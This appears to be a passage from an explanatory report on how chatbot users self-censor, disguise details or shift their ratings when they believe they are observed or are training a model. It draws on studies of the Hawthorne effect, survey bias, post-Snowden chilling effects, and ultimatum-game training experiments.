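The best example comes from clinics in the Arusha region of Tanzania. For *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients seen before a research team arrived to watch consultations and patients seen after. The quality of care that patients described rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived. According to McCambridge and colleagues, it returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations (less than a day's work in a busy clinic), while the researchers were still in the room.

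Effects don't always fade so quickly, and some take time to build up. Berkhout and colleagues cite a hand-hygiene study in which staff changed their behaviour about 14 minutes after an observer appeared and improved further after 50 minutes. They also found that in long studies the effect gradually declines as the arrangements become routine. In McCambridge and colleagues' review, only two of the 19 studies found effects beyond six months, and both relied on self-reports after repeated questionnaires.

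Reminders may prolong the effect of being observed. Daniel Schwartz and colleagues sent households five postcards that told them, and then reminded them, that they were in a study of electricity use. The postcards contained no advice and offered no reward. Scientific American's *Being Monitored Motivates Less Electricity Use* reports that these households cut their consumption by 2.7%, while households that received no postcards used as much as before. The difference disappeared when the study ended. Answers to a follow-up survey suggested that the postcards had mainly made people more aware of their electricity use.

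If chatbot users respond similarly, they are most guarded in their first few conversations, or just after reading about a court case, and then relax. Heavy users, who write a large share of the logs, would have relaxed the most. A warning that stays on the screen could lose its effect within days, while an unexpected one might work for a while. Nobody has yet followed chatbot users closely enough to measure this.

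### Answers that make people look good

Hand-washing studies measure what people do, while chat logs mostly contain what people say about themselves. Survey researchers have studied how *social-desirability bias* affects such self-reports. It is the tendency to give answers that make one look good instead of accurate ones.

Social-desirability bias can arise through impression management, where a person knows the truth but tells someone else a better version, or through self-deception, where the person believes the better version. A heavy drinker who tells a chatbot that he has a glass or two may fear that someone will read the conversation, or he may believe his answer because he has never counted. Privacy can help only with impression management. If he is deceiving himself, he will give the same wrong answer in a temporary chat, so comparing private and recorded conversations will not reveal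 the error.

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have repeatedly found that people admit less to an interviewer than on a form they complete alone. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which the share of people satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. But a gap like this doesn't show which answers were true, because people may exaggerate their satisfaction to an interviewer or their dissatisfaction on a website.

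Researchers need independent records to tell whether survey answers are true. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked a university's recent graduates about flattering and unflattering parts of their academic past, then checked the answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website. Because they also had records for graduates who didn't answer, they could separate false answers from differences in who took part.

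Graduates who used the website disclosed more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers matched the records more closely. Results for the automated telephone system, which spoke its questions, fell in between. The voice may not explain why people were less frank with the telephone system than with the website, since a telephone call also sets the pace and other people in the room may hear the answers. Still, the result raises the possibility that users are more guarded with a talking chatbot than with one they type to.

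Kreuter and colleagues also found that whether a graduate considered a question sensitive depended partly on that graduate's own record. A question about failed courses, for example, is unlikely to trouble someone who passed them all. Only people with something to hide have a reason to misreport, so the errors don't cancel out. If 20% of users have a drinking problem and a quarter of them conceal it, while nobody falsely reports one, the data will show 15%, and collecting more data won't bring the figure closer to 20%.

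These studies compare ways of asking, so they can't show what any one person would have said in complete privacy. Survey researchers have other methods for giving respondents privacy, such as adding random noise to individual answers so that nobody can tell who admitted what.

### When the effect is large, and how chatbots compare

*The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), an article about surveys of racial attitudes, names three things that must all be present for the bias to appear: a strong wish for approval, a lack of privacy, and a clear idea of which answer others would approve of. One simple way to express this is as a product. If $m$ is the wish for approval, $v$ is how visible the answer seems and $c$ is how clear the approved answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1, then

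$$\text{bias} \propto m \times v \times c.$$

If any of these factors is zero, changing the others makes no difference. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula couldn't make the question more respectable by rewording it, so $c$ is close to zero and it hardly matters who is reading. This is probably true of most of what people type into chatbots. Questions about drinking, debt, sex or a crime are different, and DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many people confide in chatbots.

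The hospital sensors and the survey of graduates provide strong evidence that a human audience matters. The survey is especially informative because the researchers matched answers to university records in all three groups. The graduates were therefore equally identifiable in each group, but they were less honest when speaking to a person on the phone. A mere hint of an audience seems to have little effect. Some psychologists reported that pictures of watching eyes made people more generous, but the average effect disappeared when others combined the experiments.

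A chatbot user is alone with a machine while typing. In most cases no one reads the chat later, and anyone who does is a stranger. In this respect a chat is more like a web survey than an interview, so users should be franker than they would be with a person. This effect may be weaker when the program is conversational and remembers their name.

Being identifiable probably matters too, but few of these studies isolate it. The open observers in hospitals were human and could see which nurse had skipped the sanitiser, so comparing them with room-level sensors can't separate the effect of being identifiable from the effect of being watched by a person. Most chatbot accounts are tied to an email address or a telephone number, so a court can learn whose chat it is reading, though a contractor usually can't.

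The effect of consequences is even harder to assess, because researchers can't easily threaten their participants. Rahe and colleagues mention that a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded adherence of 80–85% over the years in the same unit where the student recorded 70%. Staff may have feared the specialist's opinion more, but the two observed at different times and may have judged adherence differently. A chat can have far more serious consequences than a bad hygiene score, yet Heppner discussed his defence with Claude even though he faced the prospect of prosecution.

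The effect is also larger when compliance is easy, opportunities are frequent and the starting level is low, according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*. Wu and colleagues' figures partly fit the point about starting levels. The effect was 41 percentage points in outpatient clinics, where covert observers recorded 24% compliance, and 11 points in intensive care, where they recorded 69%. But nurses and doctors started from nearly the same level and differed greatly in how much they reacted, so a low starting level can't be the whole explanation.

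Leaving a sentence out of a chat is even easier than using a dispenser, but a chatbot user, unlike a nurse or a survey respondent, can get a worse answer as a result. A graduate who hides a failed course from a survey interviewer loses nothing, while someone who hides their drinking when asking about a new medicine may get dangerous advice. Users are therefore probably more willing to leave out details that don't affect the answer, such as an employer's name, than facts that do. This is an inference from their incentives, and it assumes that they know which facts matter.

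The 23-point gap between open and covert observation in Taiwan is therefore a poor guide to chatbots, because the observer stood nearby, the rule was explicit and the employer cared about the score. The electricity study is closer to chatbot use, since the observer was distant, the records were automatic and the stakes were low. It found a change of under 3%, even with regular reminders. But every household uses electricity, and nobody is much ashamed of it. Chatbot conversations could show the same small average change if requests for recipes and code barely changed but the few conversations about an affair or an addiction changed a lot.

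## Self-censorship: the questions and details people leave out

Suppose a nurse who drinks before her shifts wants to ask a chatbot how to stop. She pictures someone who might read the message, perhaps her manager, a licensing board, or her son, who shares her tablet. What she writes depends on how much she needs the answer and how much that reader could hurt her.

### From an imagined reader to a gap in the log

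One way to describe her choice is to treat each detail separately. She includes a detail if

$$b > p \times h,$$

where $b$ is how much the detail improves the answer, $p$ is the chance, as she sees it, that the reader will come across it, and $h$ is the harm if they do. Hardly anyone works this out consciously, but it explains why the same person can be frank in one sentence and guarded in the next. The amount she drinks matters a great deal to the answer, because heavy drinkers can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly. Her hospital's name adds nothing, so even a remote risk is reason enough to omit it. Her profession is a harder call. Revealing it could cost her the job, but a chatbot that knew it might suggest a confidential programme for nurses.

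If some or all of the question seems too risky, she can protect herself in several ways, and each affects the data differently.

| What the nurse does | What the ordinary chat log contains |
|---|---|
| Drops the question | Nothing, and no sign that she wanted to ask |
| Leaves out her profession | A true question with less context |
| Asks for "a friend" who works in an office | A complete-looking question with false facts |
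| Uses a temporary chat or a model on her own computer | Nothing, although she may have written frankly elsewhere |
| Deletes the chat afterwards | The full conversation, until the provider removes it |

Deletion differs from the other choices because it happens after users have written their messages. Someone who plans to delete a chat may write freely, so the provider holds a more candid conversation for a while and may use it before it is deleted.

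Users describe many of these habits in public. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analysed about 2.5 million posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The more cautious users removed personal details from their prompts by hand or with a script, used hypothetical data, deleted chats or whole accounts, and ran open models on their own machines. The posts don't show how common these habits are, and people who discuss privacy on a technology forum are probably more careful than most.

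### Searches and page views after the Snowden leaks

The best-known behavioural evidence is older than today's chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, had leaked. Researchers could then compare behaviour before and after that date to look for a *chilling effect*, a drop in lawful speech or information-seeking caused by fear of surveillance or legal consequences.

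In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) collected monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. The articles received more than 81 million views in that period. He took the subjects from a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media.

His method, an interrupted time series, compares both the level and the trend of the data before and after an event. In a simple version, the number of views in month $t$ is

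$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $t_0$ is the date of the leaks, $D_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 after it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta_1$ captures the trend that already existed, $\beta_2$ a sudden jump or drop, and $\beta_3$ any change in the trend. Without $\beta_1$, a steady decline that began long before the leaks could pass for a reaction to them.

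Traffic to the articles fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's summary of *Chilling Effects* (2016). Penney also asked 415 online workers to rate how likely each subject was to raise privacy concerns, and traffic fell more for the subjects they rated higher. A general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously produce that pattern.

Other events around the same time could still have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later figures look low by comparison. The data also count page views, not people, so a few heavy readers could have influenced the results heavily. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, accepts Penney's conclusion but cites a survey of Muslim Americans in which 77.2% knew of no other Muslims who had changed their behaviour online. People may not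 notice what their friends have stopped reading, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a very widespread change.

A drop of nearly 30% also implies that many people had surveillance in mind. Even if all of them stayed away, they would otherwise have supplied at least that share of the views. A smaller share of Americans told DuckDuckGo they knew about subpoenas for chats, so news about chatbots would have to reach more people than it has so far to cause a drop that large, unless general distrust caused much of it.

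Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for a similar change in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in eleven countries through Google Trends, which reports an index of a term's popularity rather than the number of searches. Independent raters judged each term's sensitivity in several respects, including whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. Tucker wrote in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that there were many possible reasons to expect no such change.

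One version of the paper reports that the index fell by about 10% for terms with a high risk of trouble with the government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described the change as small but definite and found it only in the United States. It called press claims that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". But Priceonomics reports that users abroad searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", while Americans did not. The two accounts may rest on different versions of the paper or different groups of terms, so the American result deserves more confidence than the foreign one.

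If the American result is right, people cut back on searches that might interest the observer in the news but kept making those that would merely embarrass them. Chatbot users may react just as selectively. News that contractors read chats would then mostly affect conversations about embarrassing subjects, while a case like *Heppner* would mostly affect those about legal ones. An analyst who looked only at the total number of sensitive conversations could miss both effects.

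Search and page-view data also reveal self-censorship only when people stop looking up a subject. A chatbot user can still ask about the subject but leave out many of the details, and a count of topics would not change.

### Co-users who can open the chat

Studies of conversational systems are smaller, but they offer evidence about how people write as well as what they avoid. People who share a chatbot account face the most immediate observers, because a co-user can open their conversations with a click. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared AI accounts, mostly with family, friends or colleagues, and interviewed 36.

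Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's chats. In the survey, 57 of the 91 statements about rules for sharing concerned privacy, such as deleting one's own sensitive questions or not reading one another's conversations. Some of these rules were only one person's assumption. In one married couple, one spouse thought they could look at each other's chats and the other thought they shouldn't.

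Interviewees who expected other people to see their chats changed their tone and their subjects. One wrote more formally and politely. Another avoided the personal worries and playful personality questions that colleagues typed into their accounts. A third considered asking the chatbot to tell their fortune from their date of birth but decided against it. Others deleted or edited what they had written, used temporary chats, or opened free accounts for a few private conversations.

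Some people also wrote to impress. A team leader who shared an account at work polished her requests for English practice to make her English look better. She also deleted chats in case colleagues concluded "she only works" or "she doesn't even know this", and kept personal questions in a separate free account. One user can therefore distort a log by adding, altering and removing material.

Song and colleagues illustrate these reactions with quotations but do not count how many interviewees toned down their language, avoided a subject or showed off. The figure of 30 out of 36 measures snooping, so it can't be used to estimate self-censorship. They found participants through their own contacts, online communities and referrals, and had to rely on what people said about themselves.

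Co-users are also likely to influence people much more than a provider's staff do. One interviewee turned down an offer to share an account with friends and joined a group of strangers instead, because friends made them self-conscious, and a contractor who reads a chat is also a stranger. Someone who moves a private question from a shared account to a free account on the same service hides it from colleagues but not from the provider. The question may still enter the training data. If it does, the shared account gives a misleading picture of its users, but the provider's overall data lose little.

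### A human operator, a chatbot's memory and a permanent record

*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of believing that a person is listening during an interview. Participants answered health-screening questions from a virtual character. The researchers led some to believe that the character was automated and others that a human was operating it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less effort to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

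The experiment helps explain why people might be franker with a chatbot than with a doctor, but it is less informative about how frank they are when a contractor may read the chat next month. The supposed operator was present throughout the conversation, so the setup was more like the student watching hospital staff than the sensors in the sanitiser dispensers.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) varied whether a chatbot said it would remember the conversation. In the study, 127 people in the United States chatted with the bot in two short sessions about a day apart. The bot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember it. In the companion's second session, it also displayed the first conversation above the new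 one. The bot asked about loneliness and lost relationships in one session, and about subjects such as music and cooking in the other.

In the emotional sessions, people rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7 with the forgetful chatbot and 5.53 with the one that remembered. The difference was significant only among those who answered the emotional questions first, whose ratings were 5.96 and 5.20. Participants who had already discussed their hobbies with the chatbot that remembered were about as comfortable as those who talked to the forgetful one, and they enjoyed the emotional conversation more. A chatbot's memory may therefore inhibit people at first but become more welcome once they know the chatbot.

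Comfort did not clearly change how people answered. They rated their own honesty at 6.58 with the forgetful bot and 6.45 with the one that remembered. The difference was not significant, but both ratings were so near the top of the scale that there was little room for one to show. Replies to the emotional questions averaged 86 words with the forgetful bot and 73 with the one that remembered. That gap could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with replies to the bot that remembered being anywhere from about 30 words shorter to three words longer. Cox and colleagues didn't read the replies, so they could not check what people had left out, but one participant who talked to the bot that remembered said they had kept some answers vague, and another said they had avoided names. That bot also promised to get to know the user, so memory was not the only difference between the two.

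In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), the lead researcher logged his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, planning to train a model on the 19,764 messages. He has a speech impairment and types what he wants to say on his phone. Within the first two weeks, he noticed that he was increasingly avoiding swear words, gossip with the doorman and dark jokes. Once, to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he switched back to an app that did not log his words.

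He had chosen to collect the data and was building the system himself, yet logging still changed how he talked. The effect grew over those two weeks, whereas the Tanzanian clinicians had returned to their usual behaviour within hours. As both the researcher and the only subject, he may have been unusually alert to such changes, and he was logging his social life, not questions to a chatbot. But unlike most chatbot users, he could compare his logged conversations with years of unlogged typing.

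Before training the model, Weinberg and colleagues filtered the messages for offensive language, which removed 269 of them, or about 1.4%. They could count those messages and look at examples, but they had no record of the jokes a user decided not to type.

### Warnings that appear before a message is sent

People may also leave details in because they are concentrating on the task. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* gave ten computer science students emails, contracts and other documents to work on with a copy of ChatGPT. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details, such as names, addresses or social security numbers. It offered to replace each one with a label, a vaguer version or a fake.

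Without the panel, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One left out a few details, such as the sender and recipient of an email, but stopped doing so in later tasks, and another barely used the chatbot. None of them replaced any details or looked for the privacy settings. With the panel, nine students tried to send messages that contained flagged details. Three anonymised everything the panel had found, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four students also began to cut details by hand before they pressed send.

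The students' reasons fit the trade-off between benefit and risk. They kept names when a summary needed them and removed social security numbers almost at once. Convenience also mattered, as one student who was usually happy to share names removed them because the panel made it so easy. Because the panel both reminded people of the risk and made it easier to avoid, the study can't show how much of the change came from a sense of being observed.

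The panel also drew students' attention to the details it could recognise. Only one student looked for other details to remove, although four more noticed some, such as a bank account number, or realised that the panel might have missed some. If a provider introduced such a tool, its logs could contain few names but still include many account numbers.

Another student stopped anonymising details after opting out of model training and turning off the chatbot's memory, trusting the company to keep its promise. If many people did the same on a real service, the most detailed prompts would come from users whose conversations never reach the training data.

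All of these findings come from ten students working with invented documents, and every student used the panel second, after an hour of practice. They risked less than someone pasting in their own lease, and they may have guessed what the researchers were interested in when a privacy warning appeared. One participant in the same team's *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* reported now removing or faking personal data, which suggests the effect can last, but that paper appears to draw on the same students.

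### Why people can confide and hold back at once

Many people discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots, which suggests that their fear of readers may not be strong. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots (2025)* found that 47% of surveyed ChatGPT users had used it for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Many AI users in DuckDuckGo's survey had also confided secrets to a chatbot, and donated chat histories show disclosure growing over time.

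These figures don't count against self-censorship, because the usual alternative to a chatbot is another person, not complete privacy. Someone who tells a doctor about their drinking knows that a human will hear it, while someone who tells a chatbot thinks only that a human might. Suppose, as an invented example, that out of 100 people with the same secret, 30 would tell a friend, 60 would tell an ordinary chatbot and 75 would tell one that kept no record. The ordinary chatbot's logs would contain twice as many confessions as friends would hear, but would still be missing a fifth of those people would have typed in private. A high rate of disclosure therefore doesn't show how much people have held back.

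Interviews suggest that hiding personal details can make it easier for people to share their feelings. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, spoke to 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Ten protected themselves, mostly by withholding or disguising details, and said this made them far more comfortable sharing their feelings. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. Another stayed vague about names and dates. Their chats may therefore describe grief or anxiety candidly but give unreliable information about who is experiencing it and when it began.

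The other eleven took no precautions, for several reasons. Some trusted the company, and five thought resistance was pointless. Five hoped their conversations would improve the technology for other people. Seven accepted that there might be some harm but cared more about immediate relief. In the earlier formula, those who trusted the company believed $p$ was low, while those who wanted relief had a high $b$. The resigned users are harder to fit into the formula. They thought someone would get their data whatever they did, so they had little reason to hold back.

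Misunderstandings also encouraged disclosure. Seven of the 21 believed that health privacy law, such as HIPAA in the US, protected what they told the chatbot, although it generally doesn't apply to such services. If they learned this, some might start to hold back even though the provider had changed nothing.

Kwesi and colleagues kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it. But they interviewed only people who used a chatbot for mental health at least once a month, which excluded anyone who never raised the subject for fear that someone would read their chats. The study therefore shows how users disguise their problems, but neither it nor chat logs can show how many people never mention them.

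### Whether prompts change after a privacy scandal

A direct test would compare what people typed into chatbots before and after a court case or a data leak, much as Penney did with Wikipedia. None of the chatbot studies described here makes that comparison. Ali and colleagues come closest, but they measured what people posted about chatbots on Reddit, not what people typed into the chatbots.

Researchers used software to pick out 30,240 posts about security or privacy, 1.2% of the total, and listed 38 events between November 2022 and July 2024. They then used interrupted time series analysis to compare the daily number of posts in the seven weeks before and after each event. Discussion of European data protection law rose around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Concern about personal data and security rose after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations,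 and discussion of company secrets rose after reports that Samsung employees had pasted confidential material into the chatbot.

These results show that news reaches at least some users and that different events prompt different worries, but they don't show that anyone typed less. A person can complain about OpenAI on Reddit and still ask ChatGPT about a rash, and someone who drops a question has no reason to post about it. After the Italian ban, some posters supported strict privacy rules and others called them "stupid", so some of the increase in discussion came from irritation at privacy law.

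## Acting differently in order to teach the model

People who leave things out of a chat usually fear that someone will read it, but users can give feedback strategically without that fear. For example, someone who enjoys a joke but doesn't want jokes in every later reply might withhold a thumbs-up, even if she knew that no person would ever see her clicks.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, put this reasoning into a model of people who use a recommendation algorithm, the software that picks the next song or video from what a user did with earlier ones. At each step $t$ the platform offers an item $Z_t$, and the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as listening to the end or clicking "like". The user's enjoyment is $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A *naive* user does whatever is most enjoyable now:

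$$B_t = \arg\max_{B}\, U(Z_t, B).$$

A *strategic* user chooses a policy $\pi$, a rule for responding to any item, that gives the most enjoyment over all $T$ steps:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right].$$

The strategic user considers how their behaviour affects later items. If $T = 1$, there are no later items to influence, so strategic and naive users behave alike. Strategic users act on what they believe about how the algorithm works, even if they are wrong. Researchers can look for strategic behaviour by changing what users believe about the algorithm or how long they expect to use it, since neither change would affect a naive user.

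Clicking "like" usually doesn't make a song more enjoyable, so a naive user has no reason to choose it over "dislike". The same applies to a chatbot's rating buttons. Some people click to express a feeling, as Meta's users did when they put hearts on goodbyes, but anyone who clicks for a practical purpose is thinking about future replies.

### Teaching an AI to split ten dollars

The most direct evidence that people behave differently when they train an AI comes from the ultimatum game, an economic experiment from 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both receive their shares only if the other player, the responder, accepts. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough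 to give up money to punish the proposer.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 online participants respond over 24 rounds to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

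People who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than those who didn't. The two groups treated fair offers alike, and whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no clear difference. The reported test statistics imply a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the groups' acceptance of unfair offers.

Rejecting an offer also cost little. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost at most 15 cents and, on average, less than one cent. Because the bonus would rise to 15% in the follow-up session, a participant could have rejected low offers purely out of self-interest, hoping to face a more generous AI when more money was at stake.

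To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told 127 people that they would later face the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would face it, and told 101 controls nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls did, and the researchers found no difference between the two training groups. The training groups differed from the controls by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as in the first experiment. This time they also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4. An AI that learned from their choices would overestimate how often people ordinarily turn down 40% of the money.

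Participants who trained an AI for others may have wanted to help them, or may have hoped that others would do the same in return. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, describes another version of the experiment in which nobody in the study would face the trained AI. The results were again similar. This makes self-interest an unlikely explanation. It also weakens the idea that participants were trying to help others, since rejecting an offer helps nobody if the AI never plays again. Participants may have assumed that someone would use the AI elsewhere, or the mention of training may have made them think about what a fair person ought to do.

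A series of experiments gives more reason to doubt that people will make sacrifices to teach an AI for strangers' benefit. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money between two. The deciding player's 30 choices trained an algorithm, which then made one more decision for the pair. Telling deciding players that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair did not make them less selfish. They became more generous when there was a 50% chance that the algorithm's decision would leave them with the other player's share.

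Both sets of results can be right. Klockmann and colleagues told all participants that an algorithm was learning from them and varied whom the algorithm would affect, while Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't. Knowing about the training may change behaviour even if people pay little attention to who will benefit.

### Whether the participants felt watched

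*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The webcam icon could have made people behave better just by suggesting that someone was watching. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the icon to test this explanation, and people who were training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer.

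Pictures of watching eyes have little average effect on generosity, so the icon is not a very likely explanation. The control group also knew that it was taking part in a study, so a general Hawthorne effect should have influenced both groups. But even without the picture, the treated participants still knew that a system was learning from every choice. A demand effect is also possible, because telling people that their choices will teach an AI suggests that the researchers expect them to choose with that in mind, and the control group received no such hint.

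The change in behaviour also outlasted its apparent purpose. When participants came back two or three days later, the researchers told them that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to reject more unfair offers, although the first session had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. Some participants may instead have wanted to be consistent, or may not have believed that the training had stopped.

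The strategic users Cen and colleagues describe would have gone back to taking the money, because there was nothing left to teach. If chatbot users form similar habits, they may keep writing or rating the same way after they opt out of training. A study that compared the same people before and after they opted out would then underestimate how much knowing about the training had changed their behaviour.

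In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) studied how far people think through the consequences of their teaching. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Those who expected to make the later proposals would have earned the most by accepting low offers, because they would have received money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway.

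Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. This interpretation fits with *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, which links accepting such offers to analytical thinking. But someone who valued fairness more than a few cents could also reject an offer after thinking carefully. The choices alone don't reveal the reason, and the researchers did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 experiments. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

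Some of the behaviour in these games may therefore not be strategic, meaning aimed at a later result. The recorded choices still differ from the ones people would have made if nobody had mentioned training, and a model can't learn from them whether calculation, habit or a sense of duty caused the difference.

### When people don't read the notice

Participants in the 2023 experiments read about the AI training in their instructions and were reminded of it in every round. Chatbot providers mostly disclose training in policies and help pages. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) came closer to this situation by letting participants decide whether to read the details.

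The researchers considered three ways that asking for consent might change training data. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Merely knowing about the training may change people's behaviour, or it may change only if they read how the system will use their data. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants.

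Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared a brief disclosure with a detailed one. People spent about as long reading each, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. The researchers concluded that disclosure alters training data only when people engage with it.

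Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of people read such details and reject 80% of unfair offers whether or not they have read anything, while everyone else rejects 60%. A group not told about the training would include both kinds of people and reject 64%. The non-readers would then reject almost as many offers as the uninformed group, even though reading had changed nobody's behaviour. Self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, since the 2023 experiments assigned people to training at random and still found a difference.

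A chatbot's training notice presumably has little effect on what people type if they never open it. Because providers train on consumers' chats by default, many users never have to make the choice that participants faced in *Opting In?*. The participants who opted in without reading also knew about the training, but that knowledge alone did not noticeably change their choices. Survey figures on who knows that chatbots train on conversations therefore probably overstate how many people try to teach a chatbot.

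Users who have read how ratings train the model could still have a large influence on ratings, because people who know that a rating has an effect have more reason to give one. In a hypothetical case, 5% of users have read the explanation, and it changes one in five of the ratings they give. If they rate as often as everyone else, 1% of all ratings change. If they rate ten times as often, they supply about a third of the ratings, and about 7% of all ratings change. A notice that few people read could therefore matter more for ratings than for the text of conversations.

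Where the notice appears probably matters too. A sentence beside the thumbs-up button explaining that clicks train the model would resemble the reminders in the 2023 experiments much more than a paragraph in a privacy policy does.

### Likes as instructions to a music player

The trial by Cen and colleagues gives some reason to expect that people rate more when they think their ratings will affect them. The researchers built a music player similar to Spotify, recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657 of them. Each person listened in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random, so listeners' actions didn't affect which songs came next. The researchers varied only what people believed about the algorithm.

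Half the participants read that the algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The others read that the study was about what the general population liked. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about how it learned.

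People told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Cen and colleagues describe this as a 1.9-fold difference, although the ratio of the averages is closer to 1.8. Participants given no information fell roughly in the middle, about three songs from either group.

The promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who received it liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to teach the algorithm more about their taste, as the strategic model predicts for people who expect their behaviour to affect later recommendations.

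A demand effect might explain part of this, since telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think it isn't the main explanation:

- Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose. The promise of recommendations did not reveal which actions the algorithm tracked, yet it affected ratings, skips, other clicks and listening time.
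- People also changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Those told about listening time, for instance, gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing.
- Younger and older participants responded differently. When they expected recommendations, people under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older people used the other controls more.

People changed their behaviour in a way the instructions hadn't mentioned, which is good evidence that they were reasoning about the algorithm. However, someone eager to please could also have concluded that the researchers no longer cared about likes. The age difference is weaker evidence, because only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant and a wish to please could affect people differently at different ages.

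Under the strategic model, information about the algorithm should matter most to people who expect recommendations from it, because only they can benefit from acting on the information. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong sign of this. People who expected no recommendations also used the like button more when they heard that it mattered. They may have brought habits from Spotify, or they may have wanted to help the researchers. The study provides good evidence that beliefs about a learning system change ratings, but weaker evidence that people always change them for their own benefit.

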